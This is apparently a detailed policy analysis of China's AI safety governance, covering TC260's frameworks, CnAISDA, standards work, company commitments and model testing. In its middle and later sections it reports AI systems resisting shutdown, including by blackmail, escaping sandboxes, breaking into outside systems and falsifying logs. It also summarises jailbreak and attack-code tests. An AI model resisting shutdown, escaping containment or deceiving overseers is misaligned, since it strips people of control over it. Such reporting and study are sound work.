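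The phrase clearly contrasts people with machines, whereas "controllable" in the leadership's older formula was ambiguous. But it covers cases as different as a drone that chooses its own targets and a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, so an official who dismisses the risk of human extinction could still use it sincerely.

The "intrinsic and derivative" risks in Xi's speech are two of the three categories in version 2.0 of TC260's framework, which had appeared ten months earlier. (The third is risks in application.) The speech therefore used the experts' terms, or at least both texts came from the same circle of advisers. TC260 then drew on the speech for version 3.0, opening with a sentence from it that was not marked as a quotation and adopting Xi's point about risk awareness as the guiding principle.

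This exchange is good evidence that senior officials read the framework. But the leadership borrowed only its general categories. Nobody has pointed to a speech in which Xi described an AI that copies itself or seeks power.

### The essay in *Qiushi*

The Party's theory journal went further than Xi had. In the issue of 16 November 2026, an essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan) covers deepfakes, hacked water systems and autonomous weapons, then introduces its sentence about threats to human survival with the words "even more alarming". TC260 also puts loss of control at the end of a list, but Qing Yuan explicitly calls it worse than the dangers listed before it. Qing Yuan states as fact that frontier models show signs of escaping human constraint, but writes only that hostile goals and a threat to human survival "may" appear.

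The essay's term *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) is hard to translate. Many English readers have taken it to mean "intelligence explosion", the idea of AI improving itself at a runaway pace. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers understand it more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which might mean only a period of very fast progress. The rest of the sentence makes the stronger meaning more likely, since a burst of ordinary progress would not obviously lead AI to develop its own goals.

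*Qiushi*'s standing matters most in Sheehan's remark that no outlet so authoritative had used stronger language, because Chinese texts had mentioned human survival before. The commentary on the CAC's website did so after version 2.0. In November 2025, experts working for the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of dangers to "even human survival", although Concordia AI found that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. People's Daily had also printed Zeng Yi's warnings. The *Qiushi* article was new because it did not present its warning as the view of any particular specialist, whereas earlier warnings had come from named scientists and expert committees.

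Eleven days later the journal's website republished most of the first part under the title "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" 青原 still warns there that AI might threaten human survival, but the editors left out the later passages that accuse unnamed states of turning AI into a security weapon and forming exclusive clubs. If the warning had been a mistake, or had angered someone powerful, the editors would probably have cut it then. The fact that they kept it suggests that the leadership had no strong objection, though it doesn't prove that the leadership agrees.

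The essay's remedies are much weaker than its diagnosis. It recommends research on trustworthy AI, tools for detecting deepfakes and tracing software flaws, and "red lines", which it doesn't define. It also says governments should leave industry reasonable room to experiment and respect each country's right to choose its own rules. Although it reports that frontier models are already showing signs of escape, it proposes that international cooperation begin in less sensitive fields, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, because wider agreement is out of reach for now. It acknowledges that distrust between major powers is holding up joint risk assessment and limits on military AI.

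This approach is defensible, because governments that don't trust each other may need practice on harmless projects before they can share information about dangerous ones. But it makes sense only if the danger is some way off, and the essay gives no estimate of how long the world has.

### Texts that rank the risk low

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, rated self-awareness and loss of control in AGI a "medium-low" priority in a 58-page report of November 2025, summarised by Concordia AI. It ranked AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. CAICT considered the potential harm from self-awareness and loss of control very severe, but the near-term likelihood low and the technology immature. It ranked leaks of private data by chatbots higher, as a medium priority, because they happen often, though they do less harm. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring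 and technical preparation for loss of control.

This is the clearest official statement of priority available, and it shows that CAICT had considered the argument. The ranking also depends heavily on the method. A danger that doesn't exist yet can hardly score high on both likelihood and maturity, however severe it would be. Someone who gave most weight to severity could accept all of CAICT's factual judgements and still rank loss of control near the top.

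CAICT's testing followed its priorities. The same report assessed 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code from them in 32.7% of attempts. It rated two models high risk and nine medium risk. According to ChinAI, CAICT's safety benchmark began in April 2024 with topics that included "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The update for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination (confident false statements).

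Ignorance of the evidence can't explain this. Another report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("Research report on AI safety governance") (CAICT, 2026), describes tests in which an OpenAI model got around shutdown commands in 7 runs out of 100, and an Anthropic model used blackmail to avoid shutdown in 84% of runs of one scenario. It lists technology slipping out of control among the systemic problems that fixed standards can't prevent. Yet it also argues that global attention has moved from broad risks to those that hold back industry, and cites Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. This emphasis is unsurprising, since CAICT works for a ministry whose job is to develop industry.

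The ranking may also be out of date. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass their sandboxes (closed testing environments) and attack outside systems. CNA reported two incidents that probably prompted the warning. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the model repository Hugging Face, and in August researchers said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. CAICT, which called the likelihood low in 2025, might well judge it differently after these incidents, but it has not published a revised ranking.

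State Security Minister Chen Yixin, who heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on AI risk on 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* reports that his first concern was that "hostile forces" could use deepfakes, bots and generated text to spread political rumours and divide society. He also warned of AI that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. Vesti's Bulgarian report *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* ("China's double fear of AI") also lists foreign espionage, technology export restrictions, weaker public control and the use of AI in war among his concerns. Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that the essay doesn't mention human extinction.

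Chen's essay is weak evidence that China doesn't take TC260's scenario seriously, even though he outranks the committee. A counter-intelligence chief would naturally write about enemies, and an AI with goals of its own doesn't act for any of them. The essay also appeared in a magazine that the CAC manages, while the CAC was guiding TC260's work on version 3.0. The regulator evidently saw no conflict between publishing a warning about foreign manipulation on Sunday and one about self-accelerating AI on Monday.

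The essay is more useful as evidence about the security ministry, whose officials would have an important say in any emergency or inspection agreement. Their minister's account of the danger is mostly about other states. Chen named American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, as threats to China's critical infrastructure. Someone who sees the problem this way has a strong reason to want better Chinese models for defence, but no obvious reason to want everyone to slow down.

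### Binding rules and the law that doesn't exist yet

China's binding rules on generative AI still mainly concern content and ordinary security, as Zhang and colleagues concluded. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI, but the clause creates no new duties for developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes the addition as a sign of continued policy attention.

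The closest thing to a rule on loss of control is a joint policy on AI agents that the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued in May 2026. It names "operational loss of control" as a security risk and calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt and block an agent's improper behaviour, and to recover from it. Under the policy, users should keep the final decision. NDTV describes the document as guidelines, so its legal force is probably limited. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told CNA that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world.

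"Operational" loss of control, such as an agent deleting the wrong files or spending a customer's money, is a smaller problem than the one in TC260's scenario because the agent's owner can usually repair the damage. The required abilities are still the right ones to build first, because a company that can't stop an agent from misusing a bank account won't be able to stop one that is trying to copy itself. At least as CNA and NDTV describe it, the policy doesn't set a level of capability at which a developer must halt training or withhold a model.

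A comprehensive AI law could set such a level, but Chinese legislators have been slow to write one. In 2023 the State Council announced plans for an AI law. Later plans from the National People's Congress, the national legislature, were vaguer, and Concordia AI judged in late 2025 that the law was not an urgent priority. Meanwhile, legal scholars wrote model laws. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, a foreign ministry official, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation.

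Research into legislation does not yet amount to a law. Sun's statement, as NDTV reports it, leaves open whether a law would deal with catastrophes or mainly extend the existing rules on content, data and registration.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led work on one of the model laws, has proposed a much more ambitious law in an academic essay, which Concordia AI summarised in 2025. It would cover AI systems from design and training to retirement. Zhou also argued that the State Council should have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He cited scientists' warnings that superintelligent systems with the wrong goals could threaten human survival. His proposal addresses long-term risk directly, but he envisaged it as a step after a general AI law, and he admitted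 that Chinese legal scholars don't agree that even a general law is needed.

Chinese officials can already delay AI products informally. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. A written power would still matter because it would commit the government in advance to treating certain dangers as grounds for stopping, even when the economy or competition with the United States gave it reasons to go ahead.

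### Domestic and foreign readers

How much weight these texts deserve depends partly on their intended readers. If TC260 wrote its framework to impress foreigners, the loss-of-control passages might be better evidence of China's diplomacy than of its policy. There is some evidence that it did, since the committee publishes an official English translation, presents the framework as a way of carrying out Xi's international initiative, and calls for countries to share information about threats.

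Sheehan and Singer think the framework is aimed mainly at a domestic audience. Version 2.0 appeared during China's cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly met the following week and would have suited a diplomatic gesture better. China used the UN meetings to promote a different AI initiative. The framework has also produced domestic standards, which supports their argument. The argument is convincing for version 2.0 and mostly holds for version 3.0, which also came out at cybersecurity week. This time, however, the foreign ministry cited the framework the next day in response to American warnings about AI, shortly before Xi was due to meet Trump. The drafters could hardly have written such a long document in response to a weekend's news, so the diplomats were using a text that regulators had prepared for other reasons.

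Documents written for a domestic audience are more likely to be sincere, because regulators have little to gain from misleading their own companies about what worries them. But they don't show what the leadership would give up to reduce the risks. In version 3.0, TC260 calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority", a few lines after warning about self-acceleration. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk in both rhetoric and practice, and the State Council has since continued its campaign to bring AI into every industry.

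Official texts are also written to suit many offices. TC260 drew on 26 research bodies, universities and companies for version 3.0, by OhmyNews's count, and each could add a concern without having to rank it above the others. A risk can therefore enter the framework because a few people argued for it and nobody objected. Removing something else to make room, or accepting a delay to a product, would require choosing between competing interests. The mandatory standard for agents may force the first such choice, since its drafters will have to specify which failures keep a product off the market.

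## How a group of advisers built China's AI safety body

Some of the scientists and policy experts who signed warnings about AI also wanted China to have an institution to work on the problem. They launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris on 11 February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, traces the association's origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents.

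Writers who date the launch to June 2025 have probably confused it with the publication of the Carnegie study. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which helped organise the launch, reported it the next day in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

### From worried scientists to rival bids

Singer and colleagues begin their account in the late 2010s, when a small group of Chinese scientists started to worry about catastrophic risks. The worry first appeared clearly in policy in the norms Xue Lan's committee wrote in 2021, though binding rules at the time still dealt mostly with content.

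In 2023 Chinese researchers did noticeably more technical work on catastrophic risks, and senior scientists signed statements with foreign colleagues. That November, Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite fierce opposition. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), a vice minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics to the summit. The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes there, public bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities and study how to make them safer.

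The new institutes let the Chinese experts do more than urge their government to take the danger seriously. The experts could now ask for a Chinese counterpart, and point out that China had none to send to meetings with these institutes.

The first public sign of a Chinese AI safety institute came in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. The following month, the Central Committee's decision called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, which encouraged speculation that the government would create an institute. Several groups then seem to have competed for the role. Shanghai set up a local body in July and Beijing another in September, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* found no later news of the Shanghai body's activities. Websites claiming to represent a national institute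 also appeared.

Zeng Yi, who led the Beijing body, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a UN audience a slide with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. The name therefore existed at least five months before the launch.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. China was not among the network's ten founding members, although individual Chinese experts attended some sessions. DigiChina lists three possible reasons for China's absence: Chinese officials were slow, the organisers wanted only like-minded countries, or Beijing feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina thinks China missed some of the technical discussions at least partly because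 it had no institute.

### Three advisers at Tsinghua

The three most important founders had different kinds of access. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, runs Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. CnAISDA's website didn't list her, but she came to promote it publicly. In an article for the South China Morning Post, she called CnAISDA China's equivalent of the foreign institutes and urged the main AI powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their other disputes.

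Andrew Yao brought scientific prestige, and Xi praised him in a public letter in 2024. Xue Lan advises the State Council and heads I-AIIG. He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that presented AI safety as a global public good. Scientists at the Venice dialogue took up that idea two months later.

Singer and colleagues call such people "policy entrepreneurs", people who put their own effort and reputation into getting a policy adopted. Their study is less clear about who approved CnAISDA. Fu wrote only that it had government support. Singer and colleagues thought the support might have come from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, which had recently become more involved in AI governance.

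### A network without powers

CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions:

- Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number it uses;
- Peking University;
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence;
- Shanghai AI Laboratory;
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Zeng works;
- CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank;
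- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another body under the same ministry.

Unlike the others, CCID has little connection to AI safety. It coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association, so it may provide administrative support. Singer and colleagues also suggest it may be there to speak for industrial development.

A coalition allowed the government to recognise several competing institutions without choosing between them. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so this structure alone doesn't suggest weak commitment. The lack of resources is a stronger sign. Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, whereas CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, and its website was only in English.

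CnAISDA also has no regulatory power, so it can't require a company to hand over a model for testing or to delay a release. Some of its members test models, but they were already doing so before they joined. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an earlier IAPS report by Elmgren and Guest, described Chinese organisations that did parts of a safety institute's job.

The founders' declaration in Paris was more ambitious. They wanted the UN to be the main forum for discussing AI risks, national safety institutes to share what they learned, and countries to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. The last aim is hard to reconcile with open-source models, which developers can't recall after release. Fu's article defended such models on the grounds that outsiders can find their faults more easily.

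The declaration is slightly firmer in English than in Chinese. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. Setting a threshold would require someone to decide in advance how much danger is unacceptable.

The name also differs, with "safety" first in English and "development" first in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suspect that the founders wanted to stress safety to foreigners and development at home, but they may be reading too much into the translation, because I-AIIG's English report of the launch put "development" first.

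### Why the government agreed

Singer and colleagues believe that the founders were sincerely worried about catastrophe but that the government backed them mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. CnAISDA's main job was to deal with foreigners, and it took on no domestic work that might have burdened Chinese developers. The timing also fits this view. CnAISDA launched three months after the San Francisco meeting and just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, when the leadership was most interested in using AI for economic growth.

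This is a reasonable inference, though the study cites no official who gave that reason. CnAISDA's founding declaration also counts against it, because it mentions existential risk. By early 2025 many governments had lost interest in catastrophic risks, and when France and India announced their institutes that January, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. A government that wanted only to take part in international discussions could have done the same.

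The two explanations can both be true if the founders chose the subject and the government mostly cared about having a representative. In that case, the declaration is better evidence of what Yao, Xue and their colleagues believed than of what the leadership believed.

### The test in Shanghai

Singer and colleagues expected the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025 to be an early sign of CnAISDA's influence. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders would discuss frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments would follow.

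CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary, which according to Concordia AI was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on safety. Huo Fupeng, an NDRC official, told the audience that several institutions had founded CnAISDA with government support. No official had publicly confirmed this before, and his presence made it more likely that the NDRC was the sponsor. The head of CAICT warned that people could use AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

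There was less evidence that CnAISDA had influenced the leadership. According to the official summary, Premier Li Qiang repeated much of what he had said in 2024, before CnAISDA existed. CnAISDA presented a revision of the voluntary company commitments. The revision added a promise to take part in international dialogue, but it left "frontier" risks undefined and removed references to AI agents and robots.

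CnAISDA had gained recognition but produced few concrete results. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* concluded that it had so far done little of substance about global risks. The article also noted that many observers had expected the 2024 Party decision to produce a body that tested models domestically.

CnAISDA's usefulness abroad depended on foreign partners, and the United States, the most important one, was losing interest. The Trump administration preferred to talk about AI's opportunities, and in June 2025 it renamed the American institute, dropping "safety" from the title. In March it had put the Beijing Academy, a CnAISDA member, on a trade blacklist. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but it probably makes American researchers more cautious.

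### CnAISDA in 2026

CnAISDA's known activities in 2026 are mainly meetings. In March its experts joined a discussion at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign non-profit (I-AIIG, 2026). In July it organised a closed-door evening session at the Shanghai conference, which the institute describes in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). More than 70 people took part, including science officials from foreign embassies and visitors from Britain, the United States, India and elsewhere.

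Yao presented Tsinghua's work on automated safety testing, and a researcher from Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a method for grading how well developed an organisation's safety capabilities are. The event had technical content as well as diplomacy, but the research came from CnAISDA's members, not from the body itself. The participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should play, so the question was evidently still open 17 months after the launch.

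*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) includes two American analysts' differing impressions of the conference. Paul Triolo thought foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In his account, Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for and what international standards should look like. He admitted that the laboratory also develops models that compete with the ones it might test, and he saw little public evidence that it could legally demand access to another company's model before release.

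People close to the regulators told Alvin Wang Graylin that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He found that loss of control was largely absent from companies' priorities, though some safety institutions were paying more attention to it. Triolo was mostly describing researchers, while Graylin was describing regulators and companies, so both could be right. CnAISDA belongs with the researchers and has no authority over the regulators or companies.

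### The group that writes the standards

On 20 March 2026 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, announced a new AI Safety Working Group, WG9. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a centre that evaluates the security of information technology. Before this, TC260 had left AI mainly to a group that also dealt with quantum computing.

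| | CnAISDA | WG9 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight Chinese institutions | 89 organisations in April 2026, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft and Siemens |
| Main task | Representing China in talks with foreign institutes | Drafting national standards on AI *anquan* |
| Link to government | Support confirmed by an NDRC official | Part of TC260, whose chairman is a deputy director of the CAC |
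| Power over companies | None | Indirect, through the standards it drafts |

WG9's power is clearest in two mandatory standards described in SESEC's *TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). One covers chatbots that imitate human personalities, and the group's leaders expect it to be approved in April 2027. The other covers AI agents, and its current draft deals with record-keeping, emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. Some participants objected that nobody had clearly defined an "intelligent agent", that the technology was immature, and that binding rules might hold back innovation. CnAISDA's declarations don't oblige companies to do anything, so nobody needs to raise such objections to them.

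Other bodies also shape WG9's standards, however. The CAC proposed the standard on agents, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is leading the drafting. The group also works on many other subjects. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 representatives discussed 16 proposed standards at the group's second meeting, in May. Zhou told the first meeting that the group should anticipate frontier risks, but TC260's list of priorities for 2026 doesn't mention loss of control. The nearest items are the safety of agents and "guardrails" for AI systems.

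Zhou and one of the vice-chairs, Wei Kai of CAICT, also appear among the leading figures on CnAISDA's website. Singer and colleagues had predicted that CnAISDA would matter mostly by raising its members' standing, and these appointments fit the prediction. But Zhou already ran one of the country's strongest safety laboratories, so TC260 might well have chosen him even without CnAISDA.

### Tracing an idea back to its source

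The history of CnAISDA shows that a few well-connected advisers could adapt a foreign model and win government support for it in about 15 months. It's much harder to show that they changed the leadership's thinking. Singer and colleagues suggest they may have, citing Xi's mention of unprecedented risks at the Politburo's study session two months after the launch. But Xi had endorsed human control of AI in 2023, so the advisers may have succeeded in 2025 because the leadership already accepted part of their case.

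Others think the experts had less influence. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* thought safety had risen on the government's agenda largely because the technology had advanced, and only secondarily because Chinese groups had promoted safety. Geopolitechs argues that much of the academic debate on AI governance seems to have little effect on policy.

The standard on agents illustrates the difficulty. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China, and by mid-March the industry ministry and the cybersecurity emergency team had both warned about its flaws. By then, even a regulator who had never thought about superintelligence would have wanted rules for agents. But scientists had also been asking for years for reliable ways to interrupt AI systems, so the emergency shutdown provision could have come from their requests or from the concern about OpenClaw.

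A study of one successful institution leaves out the rival bids that failed. Nobody has explained in similar detail why they lost, and such an explanation would show more clearly what the government wanted. People who helped found CnAISDA also have reason to exaggerate their part in interviews.

The advisers also have routes to officials other than CnAISDA. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a meeting of an AI safety programme at the World Internet Conference (2026), which the CAC organises, and Xue attended as an adviser. If one of their proposals later appeared in a Chinese regulation, an outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether CnAISDA had played a part. Internal drafts and minutes might show this, but Chinese ministries rarely publish them.

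## What Chinese companies and laboratories do

Until China's mandatory standard on AI agents takes effect, developers there mostly decide for themselves how to handle their models' worst risks. In December 2024, 17 of them promised in writing to take certain precautions. Outsiders can compare those promises with what the companies have since tested, published and held back.

### The December 2024 commitments

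The AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the industry ministry, organised the pledge. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu (now called Z.ai), ByteDance's cloud company and the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was not among the first signatories. Yet six months earlier its chief executive had raised the possibility of a model "possessing its own intentions", according to Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* (2025).

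The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six clauses. The companies promise to:

1. appoint a leader and a team for safety, set "realistic safety risk baselines", and adopt "appropriate" measures for open-source releases;
2. have experts attack each model to find its weaknesses ("red-teaming") before releasing or updating it;
3. protect training data and users' data;
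4. secure the hardware and software that AI runs on, and plan for incidents;
5. tell the public what a model can do, where it fails and what risks it carries;
6. research frontier safety, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

The third and fourth clauses cover ordinary computer security. The second could cover dangerous abilities, but for large models it gives priority to performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could meet that commitment by checking that its medical chatbot gives accurate answers. The sixth clause comes closest to addressing loss of control, but it uses "frontier" to mean new applications and lists bias and discrimination before anything uncontrollable. It commits the companies to studying such problems but doesn't specify what they would do if they found one.

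Western companies had promised more on this last point. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers from several countries, including Zhipu, said they would set limits on acceptable risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not reduce its risks enough. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Chinese and Seoul texts and found similar and sometimes identical wording on red-teaming, transparency and safety teams. The Chinese text says more about data and infrastructure, and its line on open-source models has no counterpart in the Seoul text. But it lacks the limits on acceptable risk that were the main point of the Seoul commitments. Singer suggests that such limits would have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it would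 not repeat its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

The Chinese promises may still have had more government support. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, announced them. Singer also points out that the alliance's earlier voluntary pledges from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

When CnAISDA presented the revised version in July 2025, five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues point to a new promise to assess how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", which may refer to catastrophic misuse. DeepSeek, then the Chinese developer best known abroad, did not sign again, as AI Frontiers noted. In February 2026, 13 companies signed a separate set of commitments on agents.

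### How well the companies kept their word

A developer that promises to set risk baselines should eventually publish them, usually in a frontier safety framework that says how it will test for dangerous abilities and what it will do if a model has them. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks that November, more than twice as many as a year before. Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published one by December, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, which describes an index by the Future of Life Institute. Z.ai had broken a promise by not publishing one, since it had signed the Seoul commitments. AI Frontiers had found in October that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled those commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

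A company that has a framework may still fail to stop when it should. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) judged that the American companies' frameworks "have weak teeth", because some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. American developers also have a legal reason to publish frameworks, because California has required every large frontier developer to issue and follow one since January 2026. Chinese law contains no such duty. Part of the difference between the two countries' companies therefore comes from their laws and is little evidence of how worried the companies are.

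The fifth clause, on transparency, is easier to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that 31 of them had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch day. SemiAnalysis counted any specific result, including tests for toxic language or privacy leaks, but not general statements that a company had tested a model.

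The 3.6% figure makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. Several hundred of those models came out before any company had made commitments or were presumably minor variants of others, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies. It is harder to discount SemiAnalysis's finding that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports with some of their major models.

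Companies may test more than they publish. DeepSeek has reportedly checked its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but kept the results private. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI systems by the end of 2024. The compulsory tests mostly concern content, however, so a company that has passed them may know little about whether its model could help to make a weapon.

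The safety index has the same limitation, because its reviewers rely on public information and a questionnaire. In July 2026 the Chinese companies all ranked in the bottom half, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI had not answered the questionnaire, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and all nine companies failed on plans for controlling AI that matches or surpasses people. The December edition had given Chinese companies credit for following China's binding rules on labelling and incident reports, which Western companies lacked.

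The companies have done best on the sixth clause, which covers research. It is the easiest promise to keep, since a company can publish a worrying paper without delaying its next model. Concordia AI counted five company laboratories among China's main AI safety research groups at the end of 2024, up from two in May. Tencent and ByteDance researchers have also co-written safety papers with Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a 2026 study in which researchers from China Mobile and a Beijing university put ten leading models in dilemmas where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight of the models misbehaved more than 65% of the time, and some falsified logs when facing shutdown. Better reasoning didn't reduce the misbehavior, but shifted it from deception to open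 rule-breaking with a justification.

### Yellow lines and red lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI tried to fill the gaps in the commitments with their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. It sets a yellow line and a red line for each danger. A model that reaches the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and more oversight before work on it continues. If it crosses the red line, its developer may have to withhold it from release or stop developing it.

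One red line for biology is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Developers would check for this with standard sets of questions on dangerous knowledge and laboratory work. They would start before training, by predicting a model's abilities from its planned size, and continue after release. Zhang and colleagues want China to make such frameworks compulsory. They argue that this fits the country's existing emergency system, in which prevention and monitoring come before response and recovery.

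The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models against its own risk thresholds. The tests covered hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research without supervision, deception, self-copying and collusion between AI systems. All of the models fell in the green or yellow zones, so none crossed a red line. The laboratory used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to AI Frontiers, the work brought Chinese testing much closer to British and American practice, though the field in China was still far less developed.

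The framework is meant as a model for other developers, but three big ones still had none in December 2025, five months after its release. It is also unclear who would enforce a red line, since the laboratory can hold back its own models but has no power over those of other companies, such as Alibaba.

### Concordia AI's risk monitor

In late 2025 Concordia AI began publishing regular measurements of models from 15 developers worldwide, covering cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for how well it performs tasks that could be dangerous, and a safety score for behaviour such as refusing harmful requests and resisting attempts to bypass its safeguards. A risk index takes both scores into account, so a weak model with no safeguards may pose less risk than a strong one with mediocre safeguards, and a model's index can rise just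 because it has become more capable.

In the first round, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe. Over a year, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry. The trends differed more between companies than between countries.

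| Model family | Developer | Trend in the year to autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, Claude | OpenAI, Anthropic (US) | Low risk in all four areas throughout |
| Grok | xAI (US) | Sharp rise in loss-of-control risk |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax | DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax (China) | Early peaks in cyber, biological and chemical risk, then declines |
| Hunyuan | Tencent (China) | Steep rise in biological risk |

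The two safest model families were American, and only they consistently scored above 80 out of 100 against attempts to get round their safeguards. But Grok, also American, had the sharp rise in loss-of-control risk, and three of the four Chinese families had improved on misuse, so the table doesn't support a simple split between safe American models and reckless Chinese ones.

The figures for misuse are easier to interpret than those for loss of control. Testing whether a model answers questions about dangerous pathogens measures one danger fairly directly. On one of the two biological tests, only 15% of models refused more than 80% of the harmful questions. Nobody can safely test whether a model would really escape human control, so Concordia AI uses honesty as an early warning, reasoning that a dishonest model might misstate its abilities or intentions. Only four models scored above 80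 on the honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. A low score is a bad sign, but a model can be dishonest without being able to escape.

In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if companies fix the problems that customers and regulators notice. A chatbot that explains how to make a poison gas can cause a scandal the same day, but few people would notice a bad score on an honesty test. According to the new version of the platform, launched that July, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Changes to the platform may explain some of that rise, but the indices had also risen in 2025.

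Concordia AI is partly an insider, since it co-wrote the Shanghai framework and has joined WG9, the national working group on AI safety standards. Still, its results are more useful than those of the main state-backed tester because it names the models it tests.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT tests models together with the AI Industry Alliance, and companies sign up voluntarily. In 2025 it assessed 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. Amateurs obtained attack code in about a third of attempts, and CAICT found that 9.5% of the models' outputs could do real harm without any changes. Concordia AI reports that the models refused less than 40% of the time when testers used the more advanced tricks. When testers asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted in only 53.7% of cases.

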